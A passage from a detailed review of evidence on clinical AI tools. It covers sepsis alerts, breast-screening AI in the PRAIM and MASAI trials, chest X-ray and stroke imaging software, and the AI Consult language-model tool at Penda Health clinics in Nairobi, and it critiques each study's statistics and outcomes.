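Something like this happened in SCREEN, where 11.8% of the patients with the alert had Covid-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of the others. Adjusting for time was legitimate, partly because the team had published its plan to do so before it had the results. But the whole benefit depends on that adjustment, and Covid-19 did not affect all wards equally within each two-month period.

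In Sensible Medicine's *sepsis screening decreases mortality*, a doctor objects that the paper never discusses how small the absolute difference in mortality is, and puts it at 0.1 percentage points, or one life saved per 1,000 patients screened. In fact, unadjusted mortality was slightly higher with screening, and the adjusted difference works out at about one life saved per 206 patients. The doctor also objects, more convincingly, that the trial counted only deaths in hospital and so missed any soon after discharge.

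The differences in care give more reason to doubt the 15%. A reduction that large would mean about 165 fewer deaths among the patients with the alert, all of them among the 4,299 for whom it went off. Staff gave 14.4% of those patients intravenous fluids within 12 hours, compared with 6.8% of similar patients on the waiting wards, or about 330 extra patients. They took blood cultures from 60.3% rather than 49.9%, or about 450 extra patients. If the alert saved lives through this extra care, it saved one for every two or three patients who received it, which is more than sepsis treatment can achieve. Prompter visits to the bedside may have helped in ways the records don't show, but the true effect is probably smaller than 15%.

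Other outcomes were mixed. Patients with the alert needed fewer drugs to support their blood pressure, but they had more emergency calls for cardiac arrest, started dialysis more often and had more *Clostridioides difficile* bowel infections, which antibiotics can bring on.

There is little other randomised evidence. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a trial at one Thai centre in which 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour with a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% without it. This is a process measure, and the effect of an eight-point gain on deaths would be hard to detect. Kim and colleagues also cite a large randomised trial in which an AI system with an AUROC above 0.85 did not improve patients' outcomes.

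### A weak score with good results

The Epic Deterioration Index has some of the more favourable outcome results, but it ranks poorly on accuracy. In *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, Edelson, Churpek and colleagues ran six scores on the same 362,926 stays at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. They measured how well each score predicted a transfer to intensive care or a death on the ward within 24 hours. The table also gives the median time from the first high-risk warning to the event, with each score's threshold set to match the specificity of a NEWS score of 7.

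| Score | Method | AUROC | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | Machine learning | 0.895 | 11 hours |
| NEWS2 | Points added up by hand | 0.831 | 6 hours |
| NEWS | Points added up by hand | 0.829 | 8 hours |
| Rothman Index | Proprietary AI | 0.828 | 0 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index | Proprietary AI | 0.808 | 1 hour |
| MEWS | Points added up by hand | 0.757 | 5 hours |

The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) is free, and a nurse can work it out on paper from vital signs. When the researchers set the warning threshold for each score to catch as many cases as a NEWS score of 5, only 6.3% of warnings from Epic's Deterioration Index were correct, the lowest share of the six scores, compared with 17.3% for eCART. Edelson and Churpek had less reason to favour NEWS over Epic's index than to favour eCART, which they helped develop, so other researchers need to confirm eCART's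 first place.

A score that is less accurate than a paper checklist can still be associated with fewer escalations if the benefit comes from a nurse and a doctor stopping to discuss the patient. Any reasonable score would prompt that discussion for many of the right patients. SCREEN supports this explanation, since three vital signs were enough to change what staff did. If so, a hospital could link NEWS to the same routine and get much of the benefit without buying a model. But better accuracy would still spare staff some false alarms, and the outcome studies may have overstated what the index achieved. None of these studies gave two groups of wards the same response and different scores, which would separate the model's effect from the team's.

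*AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, November 2026) summarises a Lancet Digital Health paper based on about 2.1 million admissions to 15 Danish hospitals. An earlier version appeared as the preprint *Complex models, marginal benefits*. The researchers compared how well NEWS and a machine-learning model that also used blood results and medical history predicted death within 24 hours. The AUROC was 0.902 for NEWS and 0.932 for the model.

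They then calculated the net benefit, which counts the deaths a score correctly predicts and subtracts a penalty for false alarms. The penalty depends on how many false alarms staff would accept to catch one death. If they would accept 19, and a score flags 100 of 10,000 patients and 20 of those flagged die, its net benefit is 20 minus 80/19, or about 16. By this measure, the model beat NEWS by at most 1.9 correct predictions per 10,000 patients overall. The gain was 0.9 among patients with a NEWS score of 0 to 4, and 78.1 among those with a score of 7 or more.

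These figures don't fully support the headline on Yesil's article. The study compared predictions using old records, so it can't show that an AI score helps patients at any level of risk. Even the 78.1 is less than one extra correct prediction per 100 high-risk patients. A NEWS score of 7 already calls for an urgent review under the usual rules, so the model's advantage is largest among patients whom staff should be watching anyway.

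## Image-reading AI: from more findings to better health

A tool that reads scans can find more disease without making anyone healthier. Breast screening is the best field for seeing the difference, because screening programmes read hundreds of thousands of scans in the same way and can look up later cancers in registries. In most European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). If either sees something suspicious, a small group of radiologists decides whether to recall the woman for more tests.

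### The jobs a reading tool can do

AI can enter this procedure at different points, and each brings its own risk.

| Job | What the software does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader | Replaces one of the two radiologists | The programme loses cancers that only the replaced radiologist would have found |
| Extra reader | Adds an opinion to those of both radiologists | More scans go to group discussion, and no radiologist has less to read |
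| Sorting by risk | Sends low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two | A single radiologist is the only check on a cancer the software scored too low |
| Detection support | Marks suspicious areas for the radiologist | The radiologist follows wrong marks or searches the rest of the image less carefully |
| Triage of the queue | Moves suspicious scans to the front | The patient still waits just as long for the next test |

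A good result for AI in one role is weak evidence for its use in another, because the comparison changes. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) reviews three prospective trials. In the Korean trial AI-STREAM, a single radiologist read each scan, and software support raised the number of cancers found by 13.8%. The software partly supplied a check that European programmes already get from a second radiologist. In ScreenTrustCAD, software replaced one of two radiologists, and the number rose by 4%. In the Swedish trial MASAI, which combined sorting with detection support, it rose by 29%. The average increase is 13%, with an interval from 17% fewer cancers to 55% more, and the review advises against using this average.

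Savings in reading time don't transfer between screening programmes either, because they depend on how many scans each programme chooses to send to two radiologists. If a programme sends the riskiest 10% to two radiologists and the rest to one, it needs 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, a saving of 45%. If it sends the riskiest 30% to two, the saving is 35%.

Even when it does the same job, the software may need new settings at each site. Ciurescu and colleagues describe a British regional programme where the software would have recalled 48.3% of women at the vendor's threshold. Local adjustment cut the recall rate to 13.0%, but a software upgrade on the mammography machines then roughly tripled it.

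### PRAIM: 463,094 women in Germany

The largest study of AI in breast screening took place in ordinary practice. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 463,094 women at 12 German sites from July 2021 to February 2023. The software, made by the Berlin company Vara, tagged the least suspicious scans (about 57%) as "normal", though two radiologists still read every scan. If a radiologist cleared a scan that the software scored as highly suspicious, a "safety net" warning showed where to look again.

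The 119 radiologists chose, scan by scan, whether to use the AI viewer. A scan counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers had submitted a report through it. The published result is 6.7 cancers found per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), with slightly fewer recalls. That result depends heavily on statistical adjustment.

The "normal" tag appeared in the worklist before radiologists chose a viewer. Some read all the scans tagged normal in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because group discussions were easier when everyone had used the same program. As a result, the AI group had a disproportionate share of easy scans. The team learned of this during the study and changed its analysis plan, weighting the groups so that they had the same mix of tags and radiologists. The middle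 row below corrects only for the mix of tags, using the study's published counts.

| Figures per 1,000 women | Cancers found, with AI and without | Recalls, with AI and without |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 6.4 and 6.0 | 44.5 and 38.4 |
| Same mix of tags | 6.9 and 5.6 | 46.6 and 36.4 |
| Same mix of tags and radiologists | 6.7 and 5.7 | 37.4 and 38.3 |

The detection rate remains higher with AI under either correction, but the finding that AI did not increase recalls depends entirely on the correction for radiologists. That correction is reasonable because radiologists differ in how many women they recall, but readers have to trust the statistical model used to make it.

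Ciurescu and colleagues object that radiologists who opted for AI may differ from those who did not. The correction for radiologists accounts for much of that difference, but not for reasons other than the tag that led the same radiologist to use AI for one scan and not for the next. The PRAIM team tested its method on a comparison in which AI could not have had an effect and found a difference of 0.8%, but the interval ran from -9.9% to 11.6%, so a bias of around 10% is still possible.

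PRAIM is better evidence that the software can work in ordinary conditions, since it covered five makes of mammography machine and ten software updates. It is weaker evidence of how large the benefit is. Vara staff were among the authors.

The team also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged "normal". Radiologists would have had 56.7% less to read, and detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. PRAIM didn't test this approach, because radiologists did read those scans, and the calculation can include only the cancers they found there.

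### Harmless cancers and missed ones

Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts, accounted for 0.6 of the one additional cancer per 1,000 women in the AI group. The rate of invasive cancer was 5.2 per 1,000 in the AI group and 4.8 in the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some DCIS never becomes invasive, but doctors can't reliably tell which cases will, so they treat nearly all of them.

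Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have troubled the patient. *Influence of follow-up, screening age, interval, and compliance on overdiagnosis* (Poelhekken, Greuter and colleagues, 2026) cites published estimates that 20% to 91% of DCIS is overdiagnosed. If the additional cases in PRAIM were typical, AI led to one to five unnecessary cancer diagnoses per 10,000 women screened. The other women with additional diagnoses may have benefited from earlier treatment.

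Overdiagnosis also makes survival figures look better, just as labelling milder patients as septic lowers a hospital's recorded sepsis mortality. Diagnosing harmless cancers adds survivors to the count of diagnosed women without changing the number who die.

Women whom radiologists recall after screening get further tests, while women they clear usually get none until the next screening. Researchers who treat every cleared woman as healthy will overestimate the radiologists' accuracy and count it as a false alarm when software flags a cancer that both radiologists missed. This is called verification bias, because whether a patient gets the confirming test depends on the reading the study is judging.

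Radiologists saw 2,233 warnings from PRAIM's AI safety net and changed their minds on 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other 1,156, and the study can't yet show how many of those women had cancer. The 204 diagnoses may overstate the safety net's benefit. The team writes that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, but in many cases the second radiologist was reading without AI and might have flagged them anyway.

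Longer follow-up reduces verification bias. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's software on 115,973 British mammograms and followed the women for 39 months. The software caught 54.1% of cancers, and the first radiologist caught 43.7%. Both figures look low, probably because the long follow-up included cancers that were faint or invisible at screening.

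### Why cancers between screenings are the better early sign

An interval cancer is a cancer diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* notes that these cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening and are more often fatal. If a tool finds dangerous cancers earlier, fewer should appear between screenings.

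Overdiagnosis can explain little of that fall in cancers found between screenings, because a harmless cancer would rarely have caused symptoms in that time. The count is also less open to verification bias, since these cancers are mostly found through symptoms, however the scan was read.

A drop in interval cancers is still only an early sign of better health, because a woman benefits from an earlier diagnosis only if treatment then works better. No image reader can prevent all interval cancers, either. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists looked back at the screening images of 46 interval cancers and judged that 17% had been missed and 41% had not been visible.

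### MASAI: 105,934 women in Sweden

In the MASAI trial, a computer randomly assigned each woman, after her scan, to have it read with or without AI, so radiologists could not steer easy cases into one group. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes how the software gave each scan in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that about a tenth of scans fell at each level. One radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. Radiologists first read each scan without marks, and the software then marked suspicious areas on scans scoring 8 or more.

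In the interim results, which covered 80,033 women, the AI group needed 44.3% fewer readings. The reduction in reading time may be smaller, because a radiologist who knows that nobody else will check a scan may take longer over it.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that, across the whole trial, screening found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, a better mix of invasive and in situ cancers than in PRAIM. About half of the additional in situ cancers were high-grade, and so more likely to become invasive.

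In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial's main purpose was to check that AI-supported reading did not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and it narrowly met that test.

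MASAI therefore gives good evidence that a programme can cut readings by 44% without a large rise in interval cancers, but it doesn't establish that AI prevents these cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which carries The Lancet's announcement, presents the 12% reduction in interval cancers as established. The "aggressive" cancers in its title numbered 43 with AI and 59 without, a difference that could also be due to chance.

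Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI (338 of 420 cancers) and 73.8% without (262 of 355), a statistically significant difference. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so finding more cancers at screening raises it even if this prevents no interval cancers. If the AI group had found its 76 additional cancers but had the same 93 interval cancers as the other group, its sensitivity would have been 78.4% (338 of 431). About two thirds of the improvement would therefore have occurred without any reduction in interval cancers.

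By the end of follow-up, doctors had diagnosed 65 more cancers in the AI group, although random assignment should have given both groups about the same number. Chance may explain some of the gap. The rest are either cancers that would have been found later or cancers that would never have caused harm (overdiagnosis). The next rounds of screening can help distinguish the two, because earlier detection should leave fewer cancers to find in the AI group. If the gap never closes, overdiagnosis is the more likely explanation.

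The trial can't show how much of the result came from the sorting and how much from the marks. It involved 16 radiologists at one unit, nearly all of them experienced, and used one make of machine and one version of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version, 1.7, with the later 2.1 on Norwegian scans. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. Among interval cancers, the share barely changed, from 44.5% to 45.0%, so the upgrade did little to help with the cancers radiologists had missed.

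*Early Results of Using AI in Mammography Screening for Breast Cancer* points out that nobody has yet shown that AI in screening reduces deaths from breast cancer. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a 12% fall in interval cancers, a trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group, about 11 times as many as MASAI. Deaths are rarer still in the first years after screening, so programmes will have to decide whether to use AI before its effect on deaths is known.

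### Chest X-rays: a faster report and the same wait

A good detector can also make little difference when the delay lies elsewhere. AI tools for chest X-rays can move suspicious images to the front of the reporting queue. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this in LungIMPACT, a randomised trial at five hospital trusts. The trial covered 93,326 X-rays requested by GPs and turned prioritisation on or off by day. Radiologists saw the software's marks on every image, whether prioritisation was on or off.

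| Median time from X-ray | Prioritisation off | Prioritisation on |
|---|---|---|
| To the radiology report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| To the start of treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. Even if every later step moved up by the same 13 hours, a 46-day path would be only about 1% shorter. Under English guidance, patients should have a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, but only 477 patients in the trial had one that quickly, split almost equally between the two groups. Trusts lacked the capacity to report X-rays immediately and book the next test.

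In an earlier trial, radioX, the same research group cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 to 32 days, though the trial included only 49 cancers (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022, *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest*). Radiographers read the X-ray immediately and could send the patient for a CT scan the same day. A hospital that wants faster diagnosis should therefore look first at what happens after the report.

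LungIMPACT's result for time to CT is fairly precise, but many of the scans were unrelated to the X-ray. When the team counted only scans within 14 days, the median time to CT was 8 days in both groups. The result for time to diagnosis is less certain, because it comes from 558 cancers and is compatible with anything from a 17% shorter time to a 16% longer one.

The trial also can't show whether having the software is better than not having it, because both groups had it. In 53 of the 558 patients, the software found something abnormal but the radiologist's report did not. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days when both found something abnormal. Some of the 53 might have been diagnosed earlier, although the team knows of only a few definite errors by the radiologists.

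The software also created extra work for specialists. It disagreed with the report on 28,261 X-rays, and specialists reviewed 26,505 of these. The abstract gives 6,750 X-rays with findings that needed action, but the detailed results add up to 4,994. The difference of 1,756 equals the number of disagreements that nobody reviewed. By the lower count, about four in five of the reviewed disagreements needed no action.

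### Stroke scans: faster transfers between hospitals

Faster scan reading has more potential to help in stroke, because brain tissue dies by the minute. Specialists can remove a clot from a large brain artery with a device threaded through the blood vessels, a procedure called thrombectomy. Most patients in England first arrive at a hospital that can't do this and often has no specialist to read the scan, so someone has to spot the blockage and transfer the patient.

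*Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England* (Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues) studied software that helps with this step and lets both hospitals see the images at once. Of the 107 hospitals that treat acute stroke in England, 26 introduced the software together, and the study compared them with the other 81. Among patients transferred to another hospital for thrombectomy, those whose scans doctors read with the software left the first hospital a median of 128 minutes after arriving, compared with 192 minutes for the others.

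Between 2019 and 2022, the share of stroke patients who had a thrombectomy rose from 2.3% to 4.6% at the 26 hospitals using the AI software, a doubling that NHS England's *Life changing AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025) lists among its key figures. The share also rose at the other hospitals, from 1.6% to 2.6%. With the same relative rise, the 26 hospitals would have reached about 3.7%, so roughly 0.9 of the 2.3-point increase can be attributed to the software. This may understate the software's effect, because 69% of the other hospitals had also adopted such software by the end of the period.

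Comparing patients who did and didn't have their scans read by the software is less reliable than comparing hospitals. Doctors used the software for 54% of patients. These patients had more severe strokes than the rest but had been healthier beforehand, which makes them better candidates for treatment. They got clot-dissolving drugs about twice as often (17.7% against 9.0%), yet the hospitals' overall rate fell from 15.0% to 13.2% after the software arrived. If the software had doubled the use of these drugs, the overall rate should have risen. Doctors were probably using it mostly on patients they already thought treatable.

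The same selection may explain part of the 64-minute difference. The difference remained after adjustment for age, severity and time of arrival, but patients with obvious large strokes move faster through any hospital. A real effect is still plausible, because reading the scan was a bottleneck in the smaller hospitals, and the link between software use and thrombectomy was stronger there than in the specialist centres.

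Evidence on recovery is limited. In both groups, 10.5% of patients died in hospital. With AI, 47.1% of patients left hospital with little or no disability, compared with 45.6% without it. The paper gives the second figure as 7,238 of 13,293 patients, which is 54% and would favor care without AI. The 7,238 are probably the patients who did not recover well, since the reported P value fits 45.6%. Six-month outcomes were available for too few patients to be useful.

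Four authors work for Brainomix, which makes the software, although an outside body ran the analysis. England had extended AI tools to every stroke centre by summer 2024, so a later study there won't be able to compare hospitals that have the tools with hospitals that don't.

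## Language-model advice in primary care: the same tool in two studies

Image-reading tools detect a few diseases in one kind of scan, but a primary care clinician may see a cough, a rash and early heart failure in the same hour. A large language model can comment on almost any written note, so some clinics now use one as a second opinion on every patient. The best-studied example is AI Consult at Penda Health, a chain of 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who diagnoses and prescribes without a doctor after three years of training and an internship.

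Two large studies tested version 2 of AI Consult at these clinics between January and July 2025. In the first, doctors who read the records found fewer errors when officers had the tool. In the second, a randomised trial, patients did not clearly do better.

### How AI Consult works

An officer types each visit into Penda's electronic record, which has separate fields for the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines. When the officer finishes a field and moves on, the software sends everything entered so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The prompt describes Penda's setting, summarises the relevant guidelines and gives examples of minor and serious problems. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action.

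Green appears as a tick and needs no response. Yellow appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, even if they leave the plan unchanged. If the officer changes the plan, the model checks it again.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda developed much of this design through trial and error. In early tests the model commented only when the officer sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. Penda added the green tick because officers who saw nothing on the screen waited in case an alert was coming. It also relaxed the rules for red alerts about missing patient history because these alerts interrupted officers too often.

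### Why Penda replaced the first version

Version 1, introduced in February 2024, gave feedback only when the officer pressed a button and chose one of four kinds. The reply could run to several paragraphs. Robert Korom of Penda told TIME that officers used it in only about half of visits, because they had no time to read the text or felt they didn't need it.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that officers used version 1 of the tool in 46.8% of 78,366 consultations between July and September 2024. A panel of Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 of these uses. In 62% of them, the officer made no change in response to the tool. In 362 cases, the officer kept to a risky plan even though the model had given helpful advice.

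The panel judged 115 of the 1,469 replies (7.8%) to contain harmful advice, and 67 of those harmful suggestions (58%) appeared in the final record. By contrast, the advice reduced the risk in only 22% of the records where the officer's first draft had a safety problem. This suggests that officers took bad advice more readily than good advice, but the gap may be exaggerated. When the team rechecked the cases classed as major, most involved an omission by the model, such as not challenging a wrong treatment the officer had already written. In such cases, an officer who changed nothing counted as following the advice.

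Penda's quality team had earlier audited 100 uses of version 1 and found no harmful advice. At a rate of 7.8%, the team should have found about eight cases, and finding none by chance would be very unlikely. The two groups of reviewers probably had different standards for harm, so a hospital that reads a claim of "no unsafe outputs" should check who judged them.

Version 2 solved the first problem by having the model comment on every visit, whether or not the officer asks. But it could not make officers act on the comments. In its first month, officers who saw the alerts left almost as many red ones unresolved as officers who did not see them.

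### The 2025 study: fewer errors in the records

Penda gave version 2 to a randomly chosen half of the clinical officers at each of its 15 clinics in Nairobi County from 30 January to 18 April 2025. The model ran in silent mode for the other officers, so the researchers knew which alerts those officers would have seen.

From March, Penda also pushed officers to use the tool. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached them, and managers told each officer how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. Among officers with the tool, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. It stayed at about 40% among officers without it.

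The study covered 39,849 visits. OpenAI recruited 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, to rate the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which officers had the tool. They scored each part of the visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table covers the period from March onwards. The error rates are approximate because they are calculated from the published reductions.

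| Part of the visit | Errors without AI | Errors with AI | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 of Penda's 400,000 visits a year and treatment errors in about 29,000.

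When Penda phoned patients eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose officer had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 39% of patients answered. Unplanned return visits were about equally common in the two groups (6.0% and 6.2%).

Random assignment makes the fall in errors fairly convincing, but the tool was not the only difference between the groups, because the officers who had it were also coached on using it. In February, before the coaching started, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, and the interval ran from 11% lower to 3% higher. A clinic chain that installs the software without the coaching should expect a result closer to February's. Officers with the tool also spent longer on each visit, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

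The doctors often disagreed about what counted as an error. When two rated the same visit, their agreement on whether the treatment contained an error was only 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the raters did not know which group a record came from, disagreement alone would not create a difference between the groups. But it does make it hard to say what difference patients would notice from "13% fewer treatment errors". OpenAI funded the study, and its staff were among the authors.

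### The 2026 report of a randomised trial

Four days after the first study ended, a cluster-randomised trial with a different main measure began at all 16 clinics. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,691 patients who saw one of 103 clinical officers between 22 April and 16 July 2025. The team randomly assigned 52 officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to use the same record system without it.

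Research assistants who did not know which group each patient was in phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. The main measure was treatment failure, defined as a return to the clinic with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to hospital or emergency care, or a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or a death. Family doctors, who also did not know the patients' groups, reviewed each reported event.

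| Measure | With AI | Without AI | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2% | 2.0% | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Hospital stay or death | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
| Antibiotics used correctly in patients with fever | 42% | 46% | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 4.7% | 5.5% | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |
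| Treatment started after that diagnosis | 17% | 24% | 0.68 (0.37 to 1.23) |
| Child referred to a nutritionist | 34% | 29% | 1.14 (0.61 to 2.13) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Incorrect prescribing of malaria drugs did not differ significantly either, though only 59 patients received such drugs.

The notes did improve. The same panel of family doctors rated 2,000 records, and with AI the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note. Spending on antibiotics was also about 15 US cents lower per patient, while the model cost about 4 cents per patient, not counting the cost of building and supporting the software.

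Officers with the tool unexpectedly classed fewer patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes (50% compared with 54%), and the difference was statistically significant. The team suggests that the tool helped officers recognise that some of these patients already had diabetes. For that to explain the difference, the AI group would need more than 100 extra patients with known diabetes. The difference may also be due to chance, because the study compared so many measures.

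The trial was too small to detect the benefit that the 2025 study would predict. The team had planned it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. If failures had fallen in line with treatment errors, by about 13%, the rate would have dropped only from 2.0% to about 1.7%. The difficulty was this ambitious target. The paper partly attributes the trial's low precision to fewer failures than expected, but 2.0% is the rate the team had assumed for the group without AI. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, estimates that a trial would need about 139,000 people, according to NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*.

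### Why the raw and adjusted figures point opposite ways

Patients in the AI group had slightly more treatment failures (2.2% against 2.0%), but after adjustment for the clinic and officer each patient saw, their odds of failure were 23% lower (adjusted odds ratio 0.77).

The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, Pipeline had 90 and 585, and Kawangware had 329 and 24. The 16 clinics had an average of six or seven officers each (103 in total), so chance could easily put most of a clinic's officers in one group. The 2025 study avoided this by assigning half of the officers at each clinic to each group, but the trial's paper doesn't describe any similar balancing.

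Treatment can also fail more often at some clinics than at others because their patients differ. If most of the AI patients attended clinics with sicker people, the AI group could have a higher failure rate overall even if the tool lowered the rate at every clinic. Differences between months produced the same kind of reversal in the SCREEN trial of sepsis alerts. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this distortion, so the adjusted figure is the better estimate.

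The adjusted figure still deserves caution. The paper gives no failure rates for each clinic, so readers can't check whether the AI patients were concentrated in clinics where treatment fails more often. The team reports that the estimated effect favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but these are not 14 separate confirmations. Its model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average of all of them, and the pull is strong because there were only about 12 failures per clinic.

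The interval from 0.55 to 1.08 is compatible with anything from a reduction of almost half to a small increase. In absolute terms, the team estimates a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

NPR reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures in the trial, which was not statistically significant, while the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave the 2.2% and 2.0% figures. Both accounts are accurate, but on its own each would give readers a different idea of which group did better.

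### What officers did with red alerts

The trial's panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated 91.8% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4.0% as neutral and 4.2% as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

The panel judged the officer's response unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Officers ignored the advice completely in 232 cases, so in at least 484 of the unjustified cases they had followed some or all of it. In most of these, the officer probably fixed one problem and left another. A hospital that counts an alert as "acted on" whenever the record changes would miss these cases.

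But the panel worked from written records, and an officer may have had a good reason that nobody wrote down. In the 2025 survey of Penda's staff, one officer complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep tablets down.

A review of red alerts also can't show what the model failed to flag. In the 2025 study, the raters found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of the visits where the model's last verdict on the diagnosis was green. For treatment, the figure was 33.6%. Errors were more common after yellow and red verdicts, so the colours are informative, but officers shouldn't assume a plan is right because the verdict is green.

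Two deaths during the 2025 study show why it matters that officers see the alerts. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing an officer in the group without the tool. The model was running in silent mode and had raised several red alerts that nobody could see. In the AI group, an infant with a fever and low oxygen died early in the rollout, when red alerts did not appear reliably. The model had recommended oxygen, but it isn't clear whether the officer saw the advice. Penda's reviewers thought both deaths might have been preventable. They found no case in which the model's advice had caused harm.

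### Why better records may not mean healthier patients

The two studies are compatible. If treatment failures fell by 13%, as treatment errors did, there would be two or three fewer failures per 1,000 patients, which is well within the trial's interval. But the trial can't confirm such a benefit, and there are several plausible explanations for the gap between records and outcomes.

AI Consult warns officers when something is missing from their notes, and the raters judged those same notes. An officer who asks about vomiting but doesn't write down the answer may lose marks, while one who records it after a warning gains them, even though both patients got the same care. By the end of the 2025 study, notes were about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Errors fell most in history-taking, where it is hardest to tell a better examination from a fuller note.

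The measured benefit was larger when OpenAI's own models rated the records than when doctors did. Treatment errors fell by 21.5% in GPT-4.1's ratings, compared with 12.7% in the doctors'. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that officers may have learned to write notes that satisfy a language model. This can't explain the whole improvement, because the raters also saw fewer inappropriate prescriptions, which reflect what officers did as well as what they wrote.

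Treatment errors seldom change how patients feel over the next two weeks. The raters found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without AI, yet only about 4% of the patients reached by phone said they were not feeling better. Most people with a cold recover whatever the officer prescribes. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, argues in the University of Birmingham announcement that even real improvements in clinical reasoning may make only small differences to outcomes when many conditions get better by themselves.

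The trial's 14-day follow-up could miss harm that appears later. NPR describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a blocked nose. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought he had a cold until a yellow alert from the tool prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. If she had sent him home, he might well have recovered from the fever within 14 days, and a trial like this one would have recorded no treatment failure. Untreated high blood pressure would also take years to cause harm. But one child's story can't show how often the tool makes such a difference, and in the trial, officers with the tool did not diagnose more high blood pressure than those without it.

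Patients' reports can also make the wrong treatment look better. Of the patients in the 2025 study who the raters thought had received inappropriate medicines, 7.9% went elsewhere for care, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate ones. Some patients may have left because they expected an antibiotic and didn't get one. A tool that reduced needless prescriptions could make some patients less satisfied and more likely to come back.

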